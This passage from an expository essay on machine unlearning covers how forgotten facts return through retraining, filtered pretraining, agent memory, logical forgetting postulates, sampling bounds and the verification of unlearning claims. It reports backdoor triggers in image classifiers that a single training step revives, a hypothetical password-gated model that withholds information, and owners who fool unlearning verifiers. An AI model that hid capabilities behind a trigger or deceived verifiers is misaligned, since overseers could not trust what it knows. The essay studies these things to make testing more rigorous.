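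Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which they unlearned using gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, RMU, or training on wrong answers. Three of their datasets covered facts from the model's original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The researchers unlearned plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, 628 in T and 157 in V. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three datasets, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent.

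The ratio somewhat overstates how much came back, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 61.6 per cent, which is 81 per cent of the model's original advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when it ruined the model's performance on other material, retraining restored most of the accuracy on the event dates.

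The fourth dataset gave a different result. It consisted of random names with random birth years, which the researchers taught the model just before unlearning them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2 per cent on V after training on T, so little was recovered. An earlier version of the dataset had listed some names twice with different birthdays, and the facts had seemed recoverable. Roger reports the correction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* and concludes that tests with invented facts taught at the end of training, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

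The design needs facts that do not imply one another, but family relationships often can be inferred from each other. It would not suit a forget set that contained both r and q, because a model that kept p could use q to infer r. The design also measures accuracy over a whole set, so it can't show whether one particular fact is gone.

A low score on V doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would then not recover the rest. They tried a milder case by teaching birth years to the first half of a model's layers and unlearning them only in the second half. The untouched first half must still have held the facts, and retraining raised accuracy from 35 to 83 per cent.

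### Forgotten facts that return by accident

The parts of T and V resemble the sentences that, under the recovery postulate, return to a belief set when it regains the one it gave up. In a network, though, the trigger can be much less closely related to what returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained it further, either on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, or on questions about different authors, worded like the questions that ask for the forgotten authors' full names. The similarly worded questions restored the names more consistently. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, they restored some names within a few steps of training, while the other facts about the same authors restored none.

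An earlier benchmark reported that training on text about the same topic recovers the most forgotten knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the same-topic training sets being larger, which allowed more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result at any point. A recovery budget should count the best result because anyone who wants the fact can stop training early. With equal steps, meaningless filler text restored answers to questions about Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

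Newer methods make facts harder to recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model treated with its method relearned TOFU facts more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, though still faster than a retrained model. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, three models unlearned four topics one after another, and the facts that the paper's method removed did not resurface during the sequence.

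Slow relearning is an ambiguous sign of success, however. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures unlearning by the speed of relearning, and its method adds noise during gradient ascent to slow it. A network that relearned r more slowly than one that never had it would satisfy the definition above, but it might only have become harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had made resistant to further training. After trying many settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model.

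Facts can also return during routine maintenance. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which turn simple facts into numbers that a program can use to predict further facts. Each person or thing gets its own list of numbers. One common type adds the numbers for a relation to those for its first member, and treats a statement as plausible if the result is close to the numbers for the second member. Owners keep training such systems as new facts arrive.

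To remove "Mira is Otto's mother", an unlearning method changes the numbers that represent Mira and Otto. This also worsens the fit of other true statements about them. Later training repairs that fit by moving the numbers back, which also restores the deleted fact.

Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts from two public collections and then trained the systems further on other true facts. They gave a retrained reference the same update, because it too regains some deleted facts by inferring them from the rest. Their measure, leakage, is

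leakage = (rise in the unlearned system) − (rise in the retrained reference)

Each rise measures how much higher the system ranks the deleted facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one collection, with the type of embedding just described, the existing method GraphDPO leaked 0.044, which is 76 per cent of the difference between the original and retrained systems before the update. A method that accounts in advance for the effect of later training halved the leakage to 0.022. These figures come from the update, out of 48, that made each method leak most.

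Leakage is the rise in the unlearned system's score minus the rise in the reference's. If an unlearned system climbs from 0.02 to 0.10 while the reference climbs from 0.06 to 0.10, leakage is 0.04, even though both end up ranking the deleted facts equally highly. In the GraphDPO case, the unlearned system initially ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the reference did, so most of its leakage came from a difference in their final rankings.

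Bhattacharjee and colleagues found even faster recovery in their backdoor experiments, where editing one layer had cut a hidden trigger's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent. When the edited layer was the last one, a single training step on 128 images, eight of which carried the trigger, restored the rate to between 76 and 100 per cent. Recovery from other edits took up to ten steps. A clean network given the same step stayed at 1 to 2 per cent, which suggests that the eight images were not simply teaching the trigger afresh.

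### Networks that never had the material

Networks that never learned the material provide the clearest contrast. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to hazardous biology. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, whereas existing safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid one of these safeguards but did not raise the filtered models' scores on biology questions.

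The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The budget definition doesn't treat this ability as a failure to forget, since any network that can read has it. But the ability limits what the definition guarantees, because a network that has forgotten r at a large budget will still repeat it from a document.

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio, that lets developers choose the gaps after training. Each layer of the network gets extra groups of neurons, called modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on virology, for instance, it can use everything it has already learned, but only the virology module changes. Deleting that module after training removes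 what the module learned. With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

In models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed the ability to predict text on its subject about as well as filtering did. GRAM also resisted recovery about as well as filtering after a small amount of training on the removed subject, while a small amount of such training easily undid unlearning applied after the original training. Anthropic has not used the method in its released models, and it warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. GRAM also requires developers to choose the subjects before training, so it is too late to use it when a family asks a company to remove r from an existing model. Developers would also have been unlikely to give one fact about one grandmother its own module.

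### Agents with memory and search

A language model often works as part of an agent, a system that also keeps notes between conversations and uses tools such as web search. Even if the model has lost r, the agent may have saved a conversation about Lena's family, a summary of it, and an index entry that points to both. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, extend the definition of forgetting to the whole system. Someone first declares an access boundary, which fixes the sources and strategies that count. The agent has forgotten the target facts if

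highest expected recovery within the boundary ≤ ε_f

and its performance on other tasks has dropped by no more than a second threshold, ε_r. The highest value is over all the permitted ways of questioning the agent and all the permitted combinations of memory and tools.

This limit is absolute, meaning that it does not compare the tested agent with another agent. If a public register states r and the boundary includes web search, even an agent that never had r would fail it. Comparing the tested agent with such an agent, as the budget definition does, would count only what the tested agent contributes beyond the register.

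Lin and colleagues tested the idea on TOFU's invented authors. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B after one unlearning method. The scores measure word overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones. Before unlearning, the model alone scored about 43 per cent on both sets.

| What the agent could use | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 16.8% | 19.1% |
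| Model and memory | 30.1% | 48.8% |
| Model and search | 14.9% | 18.7% |
| Model, memory and search | 36.9% | 63.0% |

The model that seemed to have forgotten the most when tested alone recovered the most as part of a full agent. The reason is unclear. Lin and colleagues say that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but they also describe the memory as containing no record of the forgotten author. If there was no such record, the higher score may only mean that the agent generally wrote better answers, as the larger gain on the other authors suggests. Results from an agent that never had the facts would help decide between these explanations, but the published scores do not include such an agent. The low scores with search are not good evidence of forgetting either, since scores fell for both sets of authors and the model often returned an empty answer.

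### Future learning and present knowledge

One could object that all these tests measure what a network can learn rather than what it already knows, because they examine it only after more training. A Spanish speaker will learn Italian quickly, but that doesn't show that she once knew Italian and forgot it.

The comparison network answers this part of the objection because it corresponds to another Spanish speaker who never studied Italian. Deeb and Roger's design gives a stronger answer. If a procedure uses no information about r except what is in the network, it cannot add any, so any answer that is better than a guess must draw on information that was already there. Relearning from documents that state r provides weaker evidence, since the unlearning method may have made the network easier to change in general.

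*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies a two-layer network small enough for researchers to read what its weights encode. They can see whether an unlearning method has removed a concept or only stopped the network from expressing it, and how easily further training brings it back.

The reply shows that information about r was present, but not that the network believed r. The twin network, which contains a disconnected copy of an older network, has no belief about r by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, yet it may relearn r very quickly. The size of a training step for a connection depends on the feature the connection carries, not on its current strength, so even the first step can move the twin's zero weights away from zero. For an owner about to publish the weights, how quickly the network can relearn r matters more than what it currently believes.

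The definition can also make the opposite error and count information as forgotten when it is still in the weights. Roger imagines a model that withholds information unless the prompt contains a password, and that also resists all further training. Without the password, nobody could recover the information with any feasible amount of resources. He doubts that anyone can make a model that resistant when attackers have full access to it. If someone could, the model would have forgotten the information relative to everyone who doesn't know the password.

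## Which logical conditions can be tested on a network

Logical conditions on forgetting usually apply to every sentence in a language, or to everything someone might later add to a knowledge base. A logician can prove that an operation meets such a condition, but someone testing a trained network can try only some questions and additions. One failed test shows that the network violates the condition, but passing them all doesn't prove that it meets the condition. Confirming that requires a proof about the procedure that produced the network, or a network small enough to check completely.

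The table is our own attempt to translate seven logical conditions. "Reference" means a network retrained without the forget set.

| Logical condition | Nearest condition on a network | Access | What a test can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No permitted question reveals r more often than with the reference | Outputs and a reference; activations or weights for stricter versions | Refute | Thousands of questions, plus retraining |
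| Vacuity | A request to forget something the network never knew changes none of its answers | Outputs before and after a trial request | Refute; identical weights confirm it for that request | One extra run of the method |
| Inclusion | The network asserts nothing that it did not assert before | Answer probabilities before and after | Refute | Questions about anything the method might have taught |
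| Independence from wording | Requests that state r in different words have the same effect | Outputs after several runs | Refute | One run per wording |
| Preservation of unrelated consequences | Answers that do not depend on r stay the same | Outputs before and after | Refute; a sample can limit the share lost | A list of what depends on r |
| Recovery (reversed) | Relearning some forgotten facts does not bring back the others | Further training and a reference | Refute | Training runs on both networks |
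| Strong persistence | The network and the reference respond alike to any later training on other material | Further training and a reference | Refute; a proof about the method can confirm | Two training runs per addition |

### Three networks that pass one test and fail another

Every definition of unlearning includes some version of success, but a network can satisfy one version and violate another.

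A network retrained without the documents that state r fully meets the definition based on training data. But if it still infers r from p and q and answers "Mira", it has not forgotten r by the behavioural definition.

A network can also stop producing r and still store it. The twin network is an artificial case, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar with an existing method called SalUn. In image classifiers with a backdoor, a simplified version of SalUn cut the backdoor's success rate from 77–100 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. When they trained a new output layer on the treated networks' features, the rate returned to 79–100 per cent.

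Finally, a network may lack r at one layer and contain it at another. In the same study, an image classifier was edited to forget a class, but the class reappeared one layer after the edit. A tester who examined only the edited layer would have concluded that the network had forgotten it.

A method that closely matches retraining, as measured by (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, rules out the last two cases, except for anything the retrained reference would also contain, but permits the first. Deep unlearning rules out the first case but permits the other two, because it concerns only the facts that a network gives in its answers. Neither definition is stricter than the other, so a tester who cares about both has to test both.

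### Changes that forgetting should not cause

Vacuity is fairly easy to test because the tester can choose the request. If the tester asks for the removal of a fact about a person who doesn't exist, the network's other answers should stay the same. In a similar control, Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited a network to forget randomly chosen images, then repeated the edit using images it was supposed to keep. The second edit changed the network's response to the forgotten images almost as much as the first, so the edit mostly lowered the network's confidence in general.

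A test can sometimes confirm vacuity too. If a method first checks whether the network knows the fact, and returns the file unchanged when it doesn't, comparing the files before and after is enough. But a company that has to delete certain documents may not be free to leave the network unchanged. Suppose the network trained on documents that state r but failed to learn r from them. The definition based on training data still requires the company to remove whatever else those documents taught the network, even though vacuity requires no change.

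Inclusion is harder to apply because a network's answer probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a network gives Mira 80 per cent, Ada 15 per cent and all other names 5 per cent, and the tester counts anything above 70 per cent as a belief. If a method removes Mira and keeps the other probabilities in proportion, Ada rises to 75 per cent. The network now has a new false belief, although the method added no information about Ada. Moving Mira's 80 per cent to "I don't know" would avoid this.

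Real unlearning methods can also make a model give new answers. Qian and colleagues asked questions that require applying a general rule to a particular case. A Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on these questions rose by 55 per cent after one method, attention shifting. The method may have changed how the model answers rather than what it believes, but a tester who sees only outputs can't tell.

Independence from wording is strictly a condition on the request to forget, so testing it requires running the method separately for each wording. Varying the question takes much less computing. Qian and colleagues compared direct questions with questions that use an alias for the subject. After RMU, accuracy fell by 22 per cent on direct questions and by 82 per cent on alias questions. After the task vector method, it fell by 59 per cent on direct questions and by 40 per cent on alias questions. Using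 an alias can therefore make forgetting look either better or worse. A wrong answer to an alias question may also mean only that the network no longer connects the two names.

The definition by Delgrande guarantees this independence for knowledge bases, but unlearning methods for networks offer no such assurance.

Testing preservation requires first deciding which answers do not depend on r. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* uses invented families partly because public knowledge bases have too many gaps for this. Some list country A as a neighbour of country B, but not B as a neighbour of A. Questions that reliably show whether a model has a fact are also hard to find, so a test may count a fact as lost when the network still has it. Even so, sampling suits preservation better than success, because an owner may accept the loss of 1 per cent of unrelated facts, but a single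 question that reliably reveals r can defeat the purpose of forgetting it.

### When recovery is a fault

Under Recovery, a system that gives up a belief and then readopts it regains everything it lost. This is useful when the other losses were side effects. If a network lost q only because it had to forget r, and Mira's family later withdraws its request, the company would want q to return along with r.

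Recovery is a fault if the network was supposed to forget q as well as r. A system can give up both in a single AGM contraction by contracting by "r or q", because a system that believes either one must also believe "r or q". Recovery then means that adding "r or q" back restores all the original beliefs. Since r implies "r or q", adding r alone also restores q.

Someone who finds r in a public register could therefore use the system to work out q, although the system believes neither. Symbol forgetting doesn't allow this. After it removes r and q from the running example, only p remains, so adding r doesn't settle whether q is true.

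Deeb and Roger found the same fault in language models, where retraining on some of the forgotten facts brought back others. The condition for a network should therefore be the reverse of recovery. After relearning some of the forgotten facts, the network should do no better on the others than a reference network given the same extra training.

Strong persistence extends this requirement to any later addition that does not mention the forgotten material. Fazel and colleagues tested one kind of addition by updating knowledge-graph systems with other true facts. Testing each other kind requires new training runs, and no finite number of runs covers every update an owner might make. Retraining a network without the forget set always satisfies strong persistence, whereas for some rule programs no result of forgetting does. A proof of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability also covers all later training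 that does not use the deleted data.

### How much a sample of questions can show

Suppose a tester draws 300 questions independently from a large pool, and no reply reveals r. If 1 per cent of replies revealed r, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. After n trials with no revealing reply, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 questions.

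The limit depends on the chosen confidence level. At 99 per cent confidence, 300 questions without a leak give a limit of 1.5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests adjusting the confidence level in small medical trials.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who evaluate drug safety, warns that finding no cases of a side effect does not prove that the drug never causes it, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to whoever judges a network's replies. If the judge notices only three quarters of the replies that leak the fact, 300 apparently clean replies limit the true leak rate to 1.3 per cent.

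The calculation also requires the questions to be independent. Suppose the tester instead writes 30 questions and words each in ten ways. If the ten wordings of a question either all leak or all don't, the sample amounts to only 30 trials, and the limit rises to almost 10 per cent.

The average can be low even when some questions always reveal r. If one question in 200 reveals r every time and the others never do, a random sample of 300 questions has a 22 per cent chance of including none that reveal it. The 1 per cent limit also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the sample, not to questions chosen to extract r.

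A network can also give different replies to the same question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that checking only one fixed reply per question can falsely suggest that unlearning has worked. They propose measures that cover the whole range of a model's possible replies and hold with high probability. In the earlier example, the refusing network's most probable reply is "I don't know", but it names Mira 9.7 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one of 30 sampled replies names her is 95 per cent.

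If the reference sometimes guesses r too, the tester has to estimate the difference between the two networks' rates. When both rates are near 5 per cent, asking each network 300 questions gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,650 questions per network.

### When the owner may be dishonest

These tests assume that the owner of the network cooperates. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, points out that companies offering unlearning may not be honest about it.

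Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, studied two ways to check that an owner has retrained a network. In backdoor verification, people mark some of their data before training, request its deletion, and check whether the network still responds to the mark. In reproducing verification, the owner supplies a record of the retraining, and a verifier recomputes the steps. They showed that an owner could pass both checks by retraining on remaining examples chosen to have a similar effect to the deleted ones. They conclude that there is "no strict guarantee" for verification.

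Their experiments are less conclusive about how much such a network keeps. On CIFAR-10, the method that passed both checks scored 82 to 84 per cent on the deleted images, depending on the version, compared with 84 per cent for honest retraining and 100 per cent for the original network. On handwritten digits, one version scored 98.2 per cent, between honest retraining at 96.4 and the original network at 99.5, which suggests that some information about the deleted images remained. A faster method scored close to the original network on every dataset, but backdoor verification detected it, and it passed recomputation only if the verifier tolerated small errors.

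Thudi and colleagues expected an arms race between forging training records and verifying them, and some later results favour the verifier. Suliman and colleagues found existing forgeries easy to detect. They also examined perfect forgeries, in which a different batch has exactly the same effect on the weights. Infinitely many such batches may exist, but it is hard to find one made up of permissible data. Dixit and colleagues proved that usable replacements are rare.

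Neither result fully addresses the retraining method of Zhang and colleagues, because it does not need a perfect copy. The owner carries out the steps in the record, so recomputing them reveals no error. The owner cheats by choosing which examples to use, and *zkUnlearner* would remove that choice by using public random numbers.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, look inside the network instead. They first showed that an owner could deceive verifiers that rely on outputs about 97 per cent of the time without changing the network's internal representations. Their own method compares the activations of the original and unlearned networks. It measures four things for each example:

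- which units are active
- how far the activations have moved
- whether the example still has the same neighbours
- how well it still fits among similar examples

The network passes if at least two of these have changed more for forgotten examples than for matched retained ones, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. On image classifiers, the method was right 98.9 per cent of the time for requests to forget a whole class and 94.9 per cent for requests to forget individual examples. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the deceptive submissions. The verifier needs activations from both networks, but not their weights or training records.

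A pass is evidence that the owner changed the network in response to the request, which is weaker than evidence that r is gone. A method could rearrange the activations and still leave r readable by a new probe. An honest owner might also fail if the retained documents support r so well that retraining hardly changes anything. Zhou and colleagues assume that the activations come from the submitted network, and they do not check whether the owner goes on to use that network.

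### Checking a small network completely

For a very small network, proof can replace sampling. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In their example, a neuron outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

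Either A or B is enough to reach the threshold if C is 0, but both are necessary if C is 1. The neuron is therefore equivalent to a formula of propositional logic, and connecting the formulas for all the neurons gives a formula for the whole network. A program then compiles that formula into a circuit that can answer many kinds of query quickly.

Shi and colleagues compiled a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74 per cent accuracy into a circuit of only 5,900 nodes. Each input image has 16 by 16 black or white pixels, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷. They used the circuit to prove that three white pixels in one image of a zero were enough to make the network classify it as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Testing the network on any feasible sample of images could not have established this.

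A tester could check the postulates for contraction in the same way. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) treats the function that a binary network computes as a belief set. Each input is an atomic sentence, each combination of inputs is a world, and the belief set allows the worlds for which the network outputs 1. For example, if a network outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the inputs a, b and c are 1, its belief set is everything that follows from "a and b, or a and c, or b and c".

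Let f be the network's function before it gives up a sentence s that is not a logical truth, and f′ the function afterwards. Four of the postulates then become conditions on inputs x:

- Success: f′(x) = 1 for some x in which s is false.
- Inclusion: f′(x) = 1 whenever f(x) = 1.
- Vacuity: if f(x) = 1 for some x in which s is false, then f′ = f.
- Recovery: f(x) = 1 whenever f′(x) = 1 and s is true in x.

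With the circuits that Shi and colleagues use, a program can combine functions with "and", "or" and "not", and quickly check whether any input makes the result 1. Given compatible circuits for f, f′ and s, it can therefore decide each of these conditions in polynomial time.

Building the circuits is the hard part. Deciding whether a single neuron ignores one of its inputs is NP-hard, although it takes only linear time once the circuit is built. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues compiled single neurons with 256 inputs after rounding their weights. The neurons kept an accuracy of 98.6 per cent with two digits of precision, but all ten attempts with five digits ran out of memory. The method is far from working on language models with billions of weights.

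### Why an unused input is not a missing fact

A circuit can prove that a network's output never depends on a certain input, which is equivalent to Boole's operation on that input leaving the function unchanged. Such a proof does not show that the network has forgotten a fact, because the atomic sentences in Aravanis's translation describe the network's inputs, not the facts it has learned.

Consider a network that answers questions of the form "Is X the grandmother of Y?" Let a be 1 if X is Mira and 0 if X is Ada, and let b be 1 if Y is Lena and 0 if Y is her brother Nils. Mira is the grandmother of both children and Ada is the grandmother of neither, so the correct function is f(a, b) = a. The output doesn't depend on b, which identifies the child, but a network that computes f still answers that Mira is Lena's grandmother. This fact, r, corresponds to the value f(1, 1) = 1, not to any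 input.

Removing an input does not remove r either. Applying Boole's operation to a gives f(1, b) ∨ f(0, b) = 1, so the network would answer yes to every question. It would then contain no information as a belief set about inputs, but its answers about grandmothers would still include r and would now also include the claim that Ada is the grandmother of both children.

A proof about outputs also does not cover anything the network computes but does not use. In the network that distinguished zeros from ones, one filter read a block of pixels near the middle of the image, but its result never affected the output. Nobody designed the network that way, so ordinary training can leave unused computations like the twin's. To find them, a tester would have to examine the circuits for the inner neurons as well as the circuit for the output.

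### A fully specified claim

The claim "the network has forgotten r" is too vague to test. We combined the definitions discussed so far into the testable version shown in the table. All figures in the table are invented.

| Item | What the claim specifies |
|---|---|
| Fact | r, "Mira is Lena's grandmother", under any name for either person |
| Forget set | The 31 training documents that state r or q |
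| Questions | 3,000 for each network, drawn independently from a published question generator, with one sampled reply each |
| Reasoning budget | Two rounds of inference with 49 published family rules, applied to beliefs the network states in reply to a published list of questions, with no outside facts about the family |
| Access | Outputs, plus 200 steps of further training on documents about other families |
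| Reference | Five networks retrained without the 31 documents, with the same further training |
| Tolerance | At most 2 percentage points above the references' average rate, with 95 per cent confidence in each comparison |

Suppose the reference networks reveal r in 4 per cent of their replies, mostly by guessing, and the unlearned network does so in 4.6 per cent. The upper limit on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. After further training, the rates rise to 4.8 and 5.5 per cent, and the upper limit to about 1.4 points. The unlearned network still believes p but no longer believes q, and r does not follow from its stated beliefs under the rules.

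The tester could then report that, on questions from this generator, the network reveals r at most 2 percentage points more often than networks trained without the 31 documents. This bound would hold with 95 per cent confidence in each of two comparisons, one before and one after 200 steps of training on other families. The tester could add that r does not follow from the network's stated beliefs within two rounds of inference.

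The confidence level accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for differences between training runs. Five references give only a rough estimate of those differences. The claim also doesn't cover a person who reads the network's activations, trains it further, or already knows q from a public register and needs only p to infer r.

If the five reference networks had trained on the documents that state q, they might name Mira 90 per cent of the time. An unlearned network that named her 4.6 per cent of the time would easily stay within the tolerance, but it would behave very differently from them. A claim that a network matches retrained ones therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.
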